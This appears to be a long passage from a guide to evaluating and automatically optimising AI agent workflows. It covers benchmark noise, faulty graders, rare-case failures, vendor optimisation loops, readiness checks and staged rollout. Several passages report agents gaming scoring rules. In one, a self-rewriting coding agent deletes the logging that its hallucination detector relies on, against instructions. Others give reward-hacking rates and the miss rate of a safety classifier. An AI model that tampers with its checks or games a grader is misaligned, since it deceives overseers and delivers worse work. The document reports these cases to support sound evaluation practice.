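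Sixteen times as much testing is expensive when each attempt takes an hour. An operator can save money by testing every candidate once and retesting only the most promising ones alongside the current version. The gate should use only the retest scores, because the retested candidates were chosen for their high first scores, which are therefore probably too high.

The coin-toss result may not carry over to simpler work, because it comes from one benchmark, one model and tasks that take many steps. Filing a ticket is a single short decision, and each score can average hundreds of these decisions, so the ticket sorter's evaluation should detect much smaller differences between versions. Programs that always give the same output for the same input can be evaluated with even less noise. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether their hypothesis applies to systems that search for such programs, such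 as AlphaEvolve. The low noise is another reason why searching for such programs has been a good early use for these methods.

### Testing an agent that has not changed

The simplest way to measure noise is to run a frozen control, which means putting an unchanged agent through the whole evaluation as if it were a new version. Any measured improvement or damage must be noise.

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a study of models that train on their own answers. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the same 200 maths problems twice with no training in between, and took one answer to each problem each time. On the second run, the model solved six problems it had missed on the first and missed nine it had solved. Anyone who thought it had been trained between the runs would have concluded that training made it lose more problems than it gained.

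Although the model was set to choose its most likely next word every time, its answers could still vary between runs because the server processes requests in batches. When Xu and colleagues sent the requests one at a time, the number of problems that changed between right and wrong fell from 16 to four. It worked better to take 128 answers to each problem and record a change only if the success rate clearly crossed 50%. By that measure, the unchanged model gained no problems and lost one.

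One frozen control may not be enough, because it is also a noisy measurement. On a set of competition problems, Xu and colleagues considered a stricter rule that counted a problem as learned only if the model failed it in all of its first 128 attempts and then solved it at least twice in a second 128. In one frozen comparison, the rule produced no false discoveries, but across 110 such comparisons it wrongly counted 5.8% of the previously unsolved problems as learned. With four evaluations of the untrained model, the estimate could still range from 2.2% to 9.8%, and it took nine evaluations to get within two percentage points of the full result.

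Measuring the noise makes real damage easier to see. On a set of 1,163 problems, one self-training method raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, but the model lost 106 problems it used to solve. An unchanged model would typically appear to lose about eight. The rerun of the unchanged agent in Wang and Qi's airline experiment, described earlier, provided the same kind of baseline.

### Luck that gets into memory

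An agent that writes to its memory during live work may skip the test, and then a single unlucky result can change what it does next. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) measured this with 256 invented tasks. Each task had two tools, one that had worked in 80% to 93% of past runs and another that had worked in 50% to 70%.

In the main test, the previous run had used the better tool and failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that failure. A new session of the same model then read the lesson and the full record of both tools, and chose one for the next run. Across 11 models, the new session chose the worse tool an average of 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson. The effect was clear in six models and below ten percentage points in the other five, all from Anthropic and OpenAI.

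Changing the instructions for writing lessons reduced the problem. When Nakayashiki told the models to judge a decision by what was known before the outcome, the worse tool's share fell to 7.5%. It fell to 3.1% when the models received the same neutral instruction for successes and failures and were allowed to write that nothing needed to change. Either change takes an operator almost no effort. However, the experiment covered only failures caused by bad luck, and an agent that discounts single failures may take longer to notice that a tool has broken.

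### Gains that come from the scoring rule

Repeating a test doesn't help when the scoring rule is wrong, because the wrong version wins every time. Zeng and colleagues suspected a faulty scoring rule when they saw gains of 10 to 40 points on some benchmarks, far more than the methods achieved elsewhere. For 27 combinations of model and benchmark with reported gains above 3 points, they read the improved prompts and skills line by line, picked the instruction that seemed most responsible for the gain, and added only that instruction to the original agent. That instruction, usually one sentence, reproduced a median of 90% of the gain.

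The rule usually adapted the agent to a quirk in the scoring. On SpreadsheetBench, for example, the grader read cells without recalculating them, so it treated every formula as an empty cell. The improved agents learned to write plain numbers instead. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the model, this kind of improvement raised the score from 35.3% to 73.7%, and the original agent with the one added rule scored 75.2%. After the researchers fixed the grader, the original agent scored 69.4% without any improvement. A user who needed a working spreadsheet would have been worse off with the improved agent, because plain numbers don't update when the data change.

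A mathematics benchmark had a different flaw. In 85 of its multiple-choice questions, one option was that another answer was right but a stronger result could be proved. This option was correct every time, so an agent could answer those questions without doing any mathematics.

Zeng and colleagues repaired the evaluations that had such flaws and rescored the same agents. The median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Held-out cases had not exposed the problem because the same faulty grader scored them.

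Noise makes shortcuts more likely to beat real improvements. It hides a real improvement of a point or two, but a shortcut helps on nearly every case, so its gain is large enough to stand out. With the faulty spreadsheet grader, writing plain numbers instead of formulas raised scores by about 30 points, and this shortcut appeared in all eight runs of one method with one small model. With the repaired grader, it still added about six points because the software that recalculated the workbooks couldn't handle some formulas, but only two of 12 newly improved versions kept it.

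Some large gains were real. The original agent for ALFWorld could see only the last two steps of its history, and two methods gained 16 to 32 points with two of the models, mostly by removing that limit. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several articles, 5 to 8 points of gain remained after the repair because the agent had become better at finding the right articles. A sudden jump in the score is therefore a reason to look for its cause before releasing the new version. An operator can repeat the researchers' test by adding the most important line of the change to the old version and checking how much of the gain appears.

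The ticket sorter could also score well without sorting tickets correctly. Suppose the general enquiries team can resolve almost any ticket, but slowly. If the agent sent every live ticket to that team, the team would resolve most of them, and the evaluator would count those as correctly filed because it checks only where staff resolved each ticket. Testing the agent on tickets recorded before its launch would reveal the problem, because the agent had no influence on where staff resolved them.

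### Rare cases hidden in an average

A correctly calculated score can also leave out the cases that matter most. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that revises its own prompt for finding symptoms in hospital notes. Clinicians labelled 400 notes, and the researchers gave the system 200 to work with and held out the rest. Shortness of breath appeared in 23% of the notes, chest pain in 12%, and brain fog, a loss of memory and concentration after COVID-19, in 3%.

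At first, the prompt contained only the name of the symptom. In each of seven rounds, a language model classified the practice notes, explained its errors and rewrote the prompt. The system tracked sensitivity (the share of real cases it found) and specificity (the share of symptom-free notes it correctly identified as symptom-free). In each round, it worked on whichever was below its target.

For brain fog, sensitivity on the held-out notes swung between 1.0 and 0.0. A rewrite meant to reduce false alarms would make the prompt miss every case, and the next rewrite would overcorrect. At 3% prevalence, the held-out notes contained only about six cases of brain fog, so getting one more case right or wrong changed sensitivity by 17 points but accuracy by only half a point. In rounds 3 and 6, the system found no cases and was still at least 95% accurate. A program that answered "no" to every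 note would have been about 97% accurate.

The researchers tried two remedies. In the first, another agent watched the scores and told the system to change direction whenever a round brought no improvement. In the second, the system finished all seven rounds, and a selector then chose the version that scored best on the practice notes. The table gives F1 scores on the held-out notes. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier finds most cases and raises few false alarms.

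| Symptom | First version | Seventh version | With steering | With selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog (3%) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Chest pain (12%) | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath (23%) | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Steering failed worst on brain fog, where the F1 score reached 0.47 on the practice notes but was zero on the held-out ones. Every change of direction was based on the same few practice cases, so the prompt came to fit the wording of those notes. The selector also used the practice notes, but only to choose among seven existing prompts, so it had far fewer ways to fit their peculiarities.

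Selection worked only modestly, since the selector chose the first version for all three symptoms and stopping after one round would have given the same results. For brain fog, the second version was better, with an F1 of 0.44, but this wasn't visible in the practice scores. Cagan and colleagues link the instability to how rare a symptom is, yet by the last round performance had fallen more for shortness of breath, the most common symptom, than for chest pain. The study used an older model and notes from one institution, so its exact figures matter less than the fact that accuracy hid a complete failure. As precautions, an operator can keep every version, including the first, and score each class of case separately.

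The ticket sorter should be tested on both a random set of tickets and a separate set of hacked-account reports. If one ticket in 500 reports a hacked account, a random set of 300 held-out tickets has a 55% chance of containing none. A gate that rejects versions for new errors in the hacked-account queue would then pass every version. The operator can add hacked-account tickets from older records and score them separately, so that overall accuracy still reflects the normal flow of tickets.

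### Agents that tamper with the evaluator

The spreadsheet agents adapted to a grader that was already broken, but an agent that can change its own code can also break a working one. Zhang and colleagues observed this in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites itself. They asked it to stop hallucinating tool use, which means writing as if it had run a program when it hadn't.

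Zhang and colleagues used a detector that relied on markers the software logged at every real tool call. If a marker turned up in the model's own text, the model had invented the call. One version of the agent removed the code that logged the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them. The detector then had nothing to find, so the version scored highly without solving the problem of invented calls. Another version made some real progress. They saw this kind of cheating more often when the agent could see the scoring functions, which supports hiding the evaluator from the agent.

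Models differ greatly in how often they cheat when given the opportunity. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker with 25 scenarios that measure reward hacking. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives much higher rates for Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). Choosing a different model may therefore reduce cheating more than any change to the evaluator.

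These rates come from tests that give the model a chance to cheat, so the rate over all ordinary work is probably lower. Gray Swan argues that agents meet such chances many times a day and that the goal should be a rate very close to zero. Some cheating also goes unnoticed. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or breaks the rules. UK AISI uses another model to look for cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds because that model may miss some cases.

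A low cheating rate is less reassuring for a self-improving agent, because the agent makes many attempts and keeps what scores well. If each attempt at a flawed task independently has a 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 attempts is 55%. At a 4.1% chance per attempt, it rises to 98%. The agent may then save the trick in its prompt or memory because the attempt scored well.

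Another model can help catch cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents programming problems that made cheating easy, for example by letting them edit the test files or write the expected answers into the program. A language model judge was very good at spotting clear cases, and held-out tests added little. Zeng and colleagues found similar judges useless for choosing between skills. The record of a single attempt can show a judge that an agent edited a test file, but not that one skill succeeds two percentage points more often than another. An operator can therefore use a model to look for cheating and repeated tests to rank honest versions.

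### Which remedy for which problem

Each of the common remedies leaves some errors uncaught.

| Remedy | What it catches | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Versions that won by luck | A faulty scoring rule | More computing for every candidate |
| Frozen controls | Differences no larger than chance would produce | A faulty scoring rule | Several extra tests of the current version |
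| Held-out cases | Changes that fit only the practice cases | Shortcuts that work on every case | Labelled cases that the agent can't learn from |
| Separate scores for each class | Rare failures hidden by an average | Failures in classes nobody listed | Extra examples of rare cases |
| Testing the evaluator beforehand | Faults in the scoring rule | Faults that only later versions expose | Time from someone who knows the right answers |

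Testing the evaluator should come first, because the other remedies can make a faulty score more precise without making it more accurate. A frozen control is a good second step, since the operator can use it to work out how many repeats the other tests need. It takes few resources when tasks are short, and the operator needs to redo it only when the model or the test changes.

Held-out cases gradually lose their value as the gate reuses them. Each new candidate tested on the same 300 tickets adds another chance that one will pass by luck, even if the agent never sees the tickets. The ticket sorter's operator can replace part of the set each week with newly resolved tickets. In a domain that produces few cases, the operator can keep a second held-out set for the final release decision and use it sparingly.

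When repeated runs are too expensive, measuring the agent's intermediate steps can help compare versions. In a preliminary analysis, Zeng and colleagues measured how often a coding agent ran its checks in a way that let it see any errors. This measure had 13 to 57 times less noise variance than the final pass or fail result. It can help detect a change in how the agent works, but a version that checks its work more carefully doesn't necessarily solve more tasks. Rewarding the agent for such steps may also teach it to perform them only to earn the reward.

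### Building the evaluator before improving the agent

*VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and tests an evaluator before improving the agent. The system works on tasks that leave a visible result, such as reorganised folders.

1. A model reads the task's instructions and describes possible end results, some correct, some wrong and some nearly correct. Ordinary software creates these as test cases.
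2. The model writes a program to judge them and revises it until it gets enough of them right.
3. The system freezes this program and uses it to score changes to the agent's workflow.
4. If the program turns out to have accepted a bad result, the system compares that result with a good one from a stronger model. It turns the differences into new test cases and revises the program, which must still judge all the earlier cases in the same way.

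The researchers tried this on 30 file-management tasks from a benchmark that already had expert-written checkers, which the models never saw. The new evaluators agreed with the checkers on all 141 generated test cases, but the same model had written both the cases and the evaluators, so this figure overstates how reliable they are. The evaluators agreed with the checkers on 113 of 122 results that agents produced later, wrongly accepting three and wrongly rejecting six.

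The evaluators were good enough to guide improvement. According to the expert checkers, the number of tasks solved rose from 6 to 18 with the weaker model, GLM-5.2, and from 27 to 30 with Claude. Part of the gain may have come from making more attempts, because the researchers didn't give the original workflow the same number.

In one of the three wrongly accepted results, the task was to copy a directory structure and put a placeholder in each empty folder at the end of a branch. There were eight such folders, but the evaluator checked only five, so the weaker agent passed despite leaving out the other three. After the system compared this result with Claude's, it added the missing folders to the evaluator, and the weaker agent then solved the task properly. The same procedure repaired the other two evaluators, but the agent still couldn't solve those tasks.

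A good evaluator was not always enough to tell the two models apart. In a second trial with 21 database tasks, the system produced sufficiently accurate evaluators for 15. Both models solved the same three of those 15 and failed the other 12. Tasks are harder still when the evaluator can't fully observe their results, and this problem ruled out three of the 21 from the start.

The method also depended on the expert checkers more than its name suggests. They determined which evaluators were accurate enough to use, and they found the three bad results that led to repairs. Li and colleagues looked at whether disagreement between the two models could have replaced the checkers. Flagging every accepted result that differed from the stronger model's would have caught all three errors, but it would also have flagged 10 of the 18 correct results. Someone would still have had to review 13 of the 21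 accepted results, which saves little work.

Most companies have no expert-written checker for their own work, but they often have employees who can recognise a good result. For the ticket sorter, experienced staff could label a few hundred old tickets, including some that nearly belong in another queue, before the improvement process starts. The operator would then compare the evaluator's verdicts with the staff's labels. After each update, the staff would check a sample of accepted results, because a new version can make mistakes that no earlier version made.

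## When is a workflow ready for automated optimisation?

In automated optimisation, a program writes, tests and ranks new versions of an agent, and people do little more than approve the winner. The usual unit is a workflow, one repeatable process with a start, an end and a result that someone can judge. Even with a good evaluator, some workflows are poor candidates because they produce too few cases or their rules change every month.

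A workflow is ready when it meets eight conditions.

| Condition | Evidence for it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stable process | No change to rules or systems planned before testing ends | Delay; stop if changes always come faster than tests can finish |
| Written definition of success | Two people can score a case from the written criteria alone | Delay; stop if nobody can write criteria that others accept |
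| Evaluator that agrees with competent people | It matches their verdicts about as often as they match each other's | Delay; stop if the people disagree among themselves |
| Recorded baseline | Scores from at least two runs of the current version | Delay, usually by days |
| Enough cases | A calculation of how many cases the expected gain requires | Delay; stop if the wait would outlast the process |
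| Fixed list of editable parts | Permissions that block changes to everything else | Delay, usually by hours |
| Rehearsed rollback | A timed restoration of an earlier version | Delay; stop if restoration is impossible |
| Gain greater than cost | An estimate that includes staff time | Stop |

If a workflow fails a readiness check, the project need only be delayed when ordinary work can fix the problem, such as measuring a missing baseline. The project should stop when no amount of preparation would help, such as when competent people don't agree on the right answer or when errors cost so little that preventing them would save almost nothing.

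### A stable process and an agreed result

An optimiser fits the agent to past cases, so future cases have to resemble them. If a company merges two support queues in June, an agent tuned on May's tickets will keep using a queue that no longer exists. Google's *Agent and Model Evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA* warns that an agent can pass its whole test suite and still drift a week after launch, when it receives inputs the tests didn't cover. The workflow must stay the same for longer than a round of optimisation and testing takes.

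Success needs a written definition because a change that fixes one case often breaks another. Microsoft's *The agent optimization loop and how we built it in Foundry* describes an agent that approves business travel. The agent lets through a $4,800 trip without the required sign-off because it never checked the budget. When the developer adds a rule about cost, the agent starts escalating emergency trips it used to handle correctly. If the definition of success covers only the expensive trip, the new rule looks like an improvement.

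A definition also has to settle which evidence counts. In OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex*, an agent studies a fictional company that someone might buy. The company's annual recurring revenue is $43.0 million in the board's slides but $36.9 million in the finance department's records. The agent's instructions are to prefer structured financial records when sources conflict. Without that rule, two careful reviewers could give the same answer opposite scores.

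To check the evaluator, the operator can have two competent people score the same cases separately and compare all three sets of verdicts. Raw agreement can mislead here. If 90% of an agent's results are good, an evaluator that approves everything will agree with a careful reviewer 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The evaluator that approves everything has pₒ = pₑ = 0.9, so its kappa is zero. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

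*Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* (Melnyk and Dai, 2026) describes a Google tool that follows the earlier rule that whatever proposes a change shouldn't also grade it.

### OpenAI's loop: graders, thresholds and retries

OpenAI's tutorial on summarising drug documents, described earlier, requires a dataset, a starting prompt and graders with pass marks. The loop then works through the document.

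1. The agent summarises one section.
2. Four graders score the summary.
3. The summary passes if at least three graders pass it or if the average score is 0.85 or more.
4. If it fails, another model reads the summary and the graders' feedback and rewrites the agent's prompt.
5. The agent tries the same section again, up to three attempts in all, and then moves to the next section.

If the third attempt fails, the model rewrites the prompt once more, and the agent takes this untested version to the next section.

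OpenAI's scores for five sections don't establish that the loop worked, although OpenAI concludes that it did. On the first section, the original prompt averaged 0.805 and failed because too few graders passed its summary. After two rewrites, the average had fallen to 0.762, but three graders passed the summary, so the loop moved on. The final prompt averaged 0.802 on the last three sections, but the original prompt never ran on them, so the two prompts can't be compared there.

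The final prompt also requires output "identical in informational content and structure to the input", which rules out summarising, even though one of the graders still checks for a length of about 100 words. OpenAI acknowledges that this loop risks fitting the prompt to the graders' immediate feedback, and recommends guardrails and human approval of new prompts in real use.

### Google's loop: a pool of prompts

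Google's Agent Development Kit, a software library for building agents, has a command that optimises an agent's instructions. Google's *Optimize agents* explains that the developer must first supply example conversations with expected answers, and a rule for scoring the agent's replies against them.

The command uses an optimiser called GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto. GEPA tries a prompt on a small batch of examples, three by default, and uses a model to propose a rewrite based on the results. If the rewrite scores higher on the batch, GEPA tests it on the validation cases and adds it to a pool. The pool keeps prompts that do best on different cases, so a prompt that handles one unusual kind of case well can stay in the pool even if its average score is mediocre. The search ends after 100 evaluations unless the developer changes the limit.

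Google's example starts with an agent that checks whether numbers are prime. Two of the three example conversations use a private vocabulary in which primes are "bad" and other numbers are "good". The optimiser infers the rule and writes it into the instructions, adding that 1 is a good number, although none of the examples mentions 1. The guess is reasonable, but an optimiser would fill a gap in a company's refund policy the same way, without anyone having decided what the policy should be.

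By default, the command omits an important safeguard, which is to hold out cases for validation. If the developer supplies no validation cases, it reuses the training cases. The GEPA example in OpenAI's tutorial has a similar fault. The tutorial describes training on one dataset and validating on another, but its code takes the validation cases from the training set. In the printed run, the best prompt raised the score on three such cases from 0.218 to 0.235.

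### Microsoft's loop: from live traffic to a pull request

Microsoft's process has more checks. *Improve production agents with closed-loop evaluations in Microsoft Foundry*, a November 2026 post, describes a scheduled loop for improving agents that already serve customers. Foundry is Microsoft's platform for building and running agents. Before the loop starts, the team must provide a sandbox for testing the agent's tools, human-reviewed outcome labels, a script that sets the release rules, and a way to send some sessions to the new version.

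1. The system scores live traffic for quality, tool use, speed and cost.
2. When quality falls, the team looks for other causes, such as a broken tool, a new kind of request or a change in the grader.
3. If a change to the agent could help, the team sets a target and the limits that a new version must respect. For example, a cheaper version must stay above a quality floor and pass every critical check.
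4. The system samples recent conversations, and people review the labels.
5. The optimiser searches over instructions, skills, tool descriptions and models, using separate training and validation cases.
6. An engineer reviews the chosen version as a pull request, the usual form for a proposed change to code.
7. The new version must pass a held-out set of regression tests before it replaces the baseline.

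Microsoft's tool can filter out repetitive messages and sample varied conversations for the test, which helps find unusual failures. But common requests are then a smaller share of the test than of live work, so an operator can't treat the score as the live success rate.

A sample results table in Microsoft's optimiser documentation shows why a team has to set its target before optimising. The recommended version raises the average score from 0.76 to 0.80, but the share of checks it passes falls from 83% to 80%. Whether to release it depends on whether the team cares about average quality or needs every reply to reach a minimum standard.

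| | OpenAI's tutorial | Google's command | Microsoft's November process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed first | Dataset, prompt, graders with pass marks | Example conversations, scoring rule | Baseline, reviewed labels, tool sandbox, release rules |
| What can change | The prompt; optionally the model | The main agent's instructions | Instructions, skills, tool descriptions, model |
| Check on the winner | None in the code; human approval advised | Validation cases, which may be the training cases | Engineer's review and held-out tests |

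Vendors' guides mostly explain how to run a tool and give much less advice on when not to use it. Microsoft is a partial exception, since it advises on when to skip its optimiser and lists problems to rule out first. In August 2026, its *Agent optimizer in Foundry Agent Service overview (preview)* still recommended against using the optimiser for production workloads.

### Baseline, editable parts and rollback

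Recording a baseline can expose measurement faults before they distort the search. OpenAI's original prompt averaged 0.805 on one section in the first loop but 0.218 on three sections in the GEPA run, with the same model and graders. OpenAI doesn't explain the gap. A team that got such different scores for one prompt should find out why before trying to improve the prompt. Microsoft warns of another fault, in which every version scores zero and no error message appears because the scoring model is missing.

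The operator also has to decide in advance which parts the optimiser may change. Google's default optimiser doesn't change tools or sub-agents. Microsoft's can reword a tool's description but can't change which inputs the tool requires. A short list of editable parts makes the search smaller and the result easier to review, and it prevents the optimiser from changing safety limits. In Microsoft's travel example, the optimiser fixes the agent by writing a $3,000 threshold into its prompt. The company would be safer with a payment system that refuses trips above $3,000 without a sign-off, because no later rewrite of the prompt could remove that limit.

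However, a list that is too short can make the search useless. If most errors come from an outdated help article, better instructions won't fix them. Reading 50 failures and noting what would have prevented each one gives a rough upper limit on the possible gain.

Rehearsing rollback matters because storing old versions doesn't guarantee that restoring one will work. OpenAI's tutorial includes a function that returns to an earlier prompt, but the function deletes every later version from the list. If the operator goes back from version 5 to version 2, the next prompt becomes a new version 3, and the logs then contain two different prompts numbered 3. A rehearsal would reveal this. The operator can release a harmless change, restore the old version, time the process, and check that the agent's memory and tools reverted along with its prompt.

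### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the current version handles 80% of cases correctly and the operator hopes to reach 85%. At the error rates used earlier (a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real gain), and with separate cases for each version, the number needed per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.80 and p₂ = 0.85, this gives 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900 cases. A workflow with 50 checked cases a week needs 18 weeks to test one version. If the current version needs a fresh test too, the total is 36 weeks, and by then the process may have changed.

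The formula assumes that the cases are independent and that the evaluator is always right. Forty tickets about the same printer failure provide little more information than one. Evaluator errors shrink the measured gain. If the evaluator wrongly accepts 10% of bad results and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones, the two versions will appear to score 74% and 78%, and the test will need about 1,780 cases per version. Fixing the evaluator may therefore be quicker than collecting more cases.

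Replaying the same recorded cases through both versions usually reduces the number. Cases that both versions get right, or both get wrong, cancel out, so only the cases where they differ can affect the comparison. If d is the share of cases where exactly one version is right and g is the net gain, the number of recorded cases needed is approximately

n = [1.96√d + 0.84√(d − g²)]² / g²

All three examples in the table have the same net gain of five points.

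| Cases the new version fixes | Cases it breaks | Recorded cases needed | Weeks at 50 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2% | 280 | 6 |
| 10% | 5% | 470 | 9 |
| 17% | 12% | 910 | 18 |

The last row applies if the two versions' results are unrelated. Even then, the operator needs about half as many cases as with separate groups, because both versions run on the same 910 cases.

Replay saves the most when a change is narrow, like one new line in the ticket sorter's prompt, and less for agents that take many steps. In Wang and Qi's airline experiment, described earlier, each small edit changed the outcome of about a quarter of the tasks. At that rate, detecting a five-point gain would take roughly 800 recorded cases.

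Replay doesn't work for some workflows. A ticket belongs in the same queue whichever version of the agent sorts it, but in a conversation, the customer's second message responds to what the old version wrote. If the new version replies differently, the recording no longer shows what the customer would say next. Replay can also repeat real actions. Microsoft warns that its optimiser calls the agent's actual tools in every test, so the operator has to connect the agent to test copies of those tools first.

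Melnyk and Dai treat invented cases as a starting point, not a substitute for real traffic. The recommended size of a test set can also be far too small. Microsoft's guide to building datasets calls 5 to 10 tasks a good balance of speed and coverage. With five tasks and four yes-or-no criteria each, one changed verdict moves the score by 0.05. Microsoft's documentation classes a gain of 0.03 to 0.10 as worth deploying, so a single verdict could determine whether a change is released.

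### What carries over from process automation

Companies faced a similar choice with robotic process automation (RPA), in which a program follows a script to click and type in existing software as a clerk would. They usually looked for tasks with high volume, fixed rules, structured digital data, few exceptions, stable software and a known cost of doing the work by hand.

The criteria of volume, stability and known cost still apply to agents. High volume now supplies test cases as well as savings. Stability means something slightly different, because an agent can often find a button that has moved, where a scripted robot may fail, but a change of policy makes the agent's old test cases misleading.

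Structured data matter less because language models can read ordinary messages. A workflow also does not need rules for every step, provided people can agree on the result. If someone can write down all the steps, an ordinary script is probably the better choice, since it costs less to run and does the same thing every time.

RPA favoured workflows with few exceptions because exceptions made scripted robots expensive to maintain. That preference partly reverses for a self-improving agent, which needs failures to learn from. The agent also has more need for a fixed list of editable parts and an evaluator to choose between versions because, unlike a scripted robot, it rewrites itself.

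### A workflow that passes: routing internal tickets

Suppose an agent sorts 2,000 IT requests a week from a company's employees into eight queues. It gets 80% right, and staff move the rest to the correct queue. The figures here and in the next example are invented.

The queues have been the same for a year, and no reorganisation is due for six months. Success means the ticket reaches the team responsible for that kind of problem, according to a two-page guide. Two experienced staff label 200 old tickets separately and agree on 188 of them, or 94%. If chance agreement is 20%, kappa is 0.93. The evaluator, which compares the agent's choice with the final queue, agrees with their settled labels almost as often. Most of its errors come from tickets that staff solved in the wrong queue without moving them, and the operator leaves those tickets out of the test.

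The agent scores 79% and 81% in two baseline runs. If a prompt change fixes 7% of tickets and breaks 2%, a replay needs 280 recorded tickets to detect the improvement, which is less than a day's supply. The optimiser may edit the prompt but not the rule that sends security reports straight to staff. In a rehearsal, the team restores the previous prompt in ten minutes.

The remaining condition is that the savings justify the cost. A misrouted ticket wastes about nine minutes of staff time, or $6. A five-point gain would prevent 100 of these a week and save $600. Upkeep takes three hours a week at $80 an hour, or $240, which leaves $360 a week. Setting up the system takes 60 hours, or $4,800, so the project pays for itself in about 13 weeks. The search costs less than $7, at one cent per run for 100 evaluations and a replay of 280 tickets through both versions.

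With only 200 tickets a week, the same gain would save $60, which doesn't cover the upkeep. The project should then stop, even though the workflow would still be safe and measurable.

### A workflow that fails: sales emails judged by taste

Suppose another agent drafts 500 sales emails a week, and managers approve the ones they like. The process is stable, rollback is easy and an unsent draft does no harm, so this might look like an equally good place to start.

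The workflow isn't ready because it has no agreed definition of success. Two managers each approve 60 of the same 100 drafts but give the same verdict on only 58. They would agree on 52 by chance, so kappa is 0.13. One likes short, direct messages and the other prefers a warmer opening. An optimiser could learn to win approval from either manager, or from a model that imitates their average, without increasing sales. Microsoft's *Design evaluation experiments* warns that without clear metrics, a team can't distinguish real improvements from subjective preferences.

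Counting replies would remedy this but leave too few cases. If 2% of recipients reply and the operator hopes for 2.5%, the formula gives about 13,800 emails for each version, so testing two versions would take 55 weeks. Replaying past cases doesn't help, because nobody knows how a recipient would have answered a different email. The agent could also raise the reply rate with misleading subject lines, which would lose the company customers later.

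| Condition | Internal tickets | Sales emails |
|---|---|---|
| Stable process | Yes | Yes |
| Written definition of success | Two-page guide | No, only managers' approval |
| Evaluator agreement | Close to that between staff | No shared standard to match |
| Baseline | 79% and 81% | An approval rate that depends on the manager |
| Enough cases | Within a day | After 55 weeks, using replies |
| Editable parts | Prompt only | Prompt only |
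| Rollback | Ten minutes | Easy for drafts |
| Gain greater than cost | $360 a week | Unknown |
| Decision | Start | Stop |

Part of the email workflow might still qualify. A program can check whether each draft has the right name, price and delivery date, so the company could optimise factual accuracy and leave the style to its managers. This narrower workflow would have its own baseline and estimate of the gain.

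### When to start before everything is ready

Teams that wait for a perfect evaluation can miss easy chances to learn. In *Evaluating AI Agents*, a guide on Microsoft's Foundry blog, aprilk (2026) advises teams to start evaluating earlier than feels comfortable. OpenAI's tutorial with the fictional company needs only five recorded runs and about 20 minutes, enough for a developer to learn a good deal about an agent's failures.

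The argument is strongest at the beginning, when the agent performs poorly and improvements are large. Microsoft (2026) shows a sample run where the score rises from 0.60 to 0.92. If those were success rates, about 24 cases per version would be enough to detect the gain. A first attempt also tests the evaluator. A team that ran OpenAI's summarising loop and read the resulting prompt would see at once that something was wrong with its instructions or its graders.

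Early learning of this kind depends on a person reading each change. OpenAI describes a common starting point in which a developer approves every change, and suggests automating more as the team comes to trust the tests. OpenAI's *Evaluate agent workflows* similarly advises developers to move from individual records to repeatable datasets once they know what "good" looks like.

This argument doesn't justify releasing changes automatically with a weak evaluator, because it relies on a reviewer to catch what the evaluator misses. Even a reviewer who reads a new prompt can spot an absurd rule but not a small loss of accuracy. Microsoft reports that its optimiser has proposed fixes that passed the evaluation but made the agent worse on inputs outside the test set. A team with 50 checked cases a week can reasonably fix the obvious failures by hand first, and wait to search automatically for small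 gains until it has enough cases to detect them.

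## How should the agent move to live work, and then to a second domain?

A version that passes every offline test can still fail on real work, so a careful operator introduces it in four stages. Each stage exposes the version to more of the live domain and puts more at risk.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | Stop or reverse if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | Which known cases the version fixes and breaks | How people react; kinds of case missing from the records | It gains no more than an unchanged agent might by luck, or fails a critical case that the current version gets right |
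| Shadow run | New kinds of input, slow or failing connections | What the version's actions would lead to | It disagrees with the current version far more than it did in the replay, or attempts a forbidden action |
| Canary release | People's reactions, effects on other systems | Rare errors, slow harm, effects of volume | Errors or complaints pass a limit set beforehand, or one severe error occurs |
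| Wider release | Rarer errors, effects of volume | Harm that nobody measures | A running total, such as refunds paid this month, passes its limit |

### Replay and shadow runs

Replay is quick and harms nobody, but it reveals little about events that are rare in the records. Anthropic met this limit with Claude Code, its programming agent, which normally asks the user before it runs a command. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, screens commands instead and blocks some of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 recorded actions.

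Anthropic had just 52 real examples of dangerous actions, and the classifier missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Collecting more is slow, because an agent has to try something dangerous in a real session and someone has to notice. The examples also came from earlier agents, and a new version with new tools may do damage in other ways.

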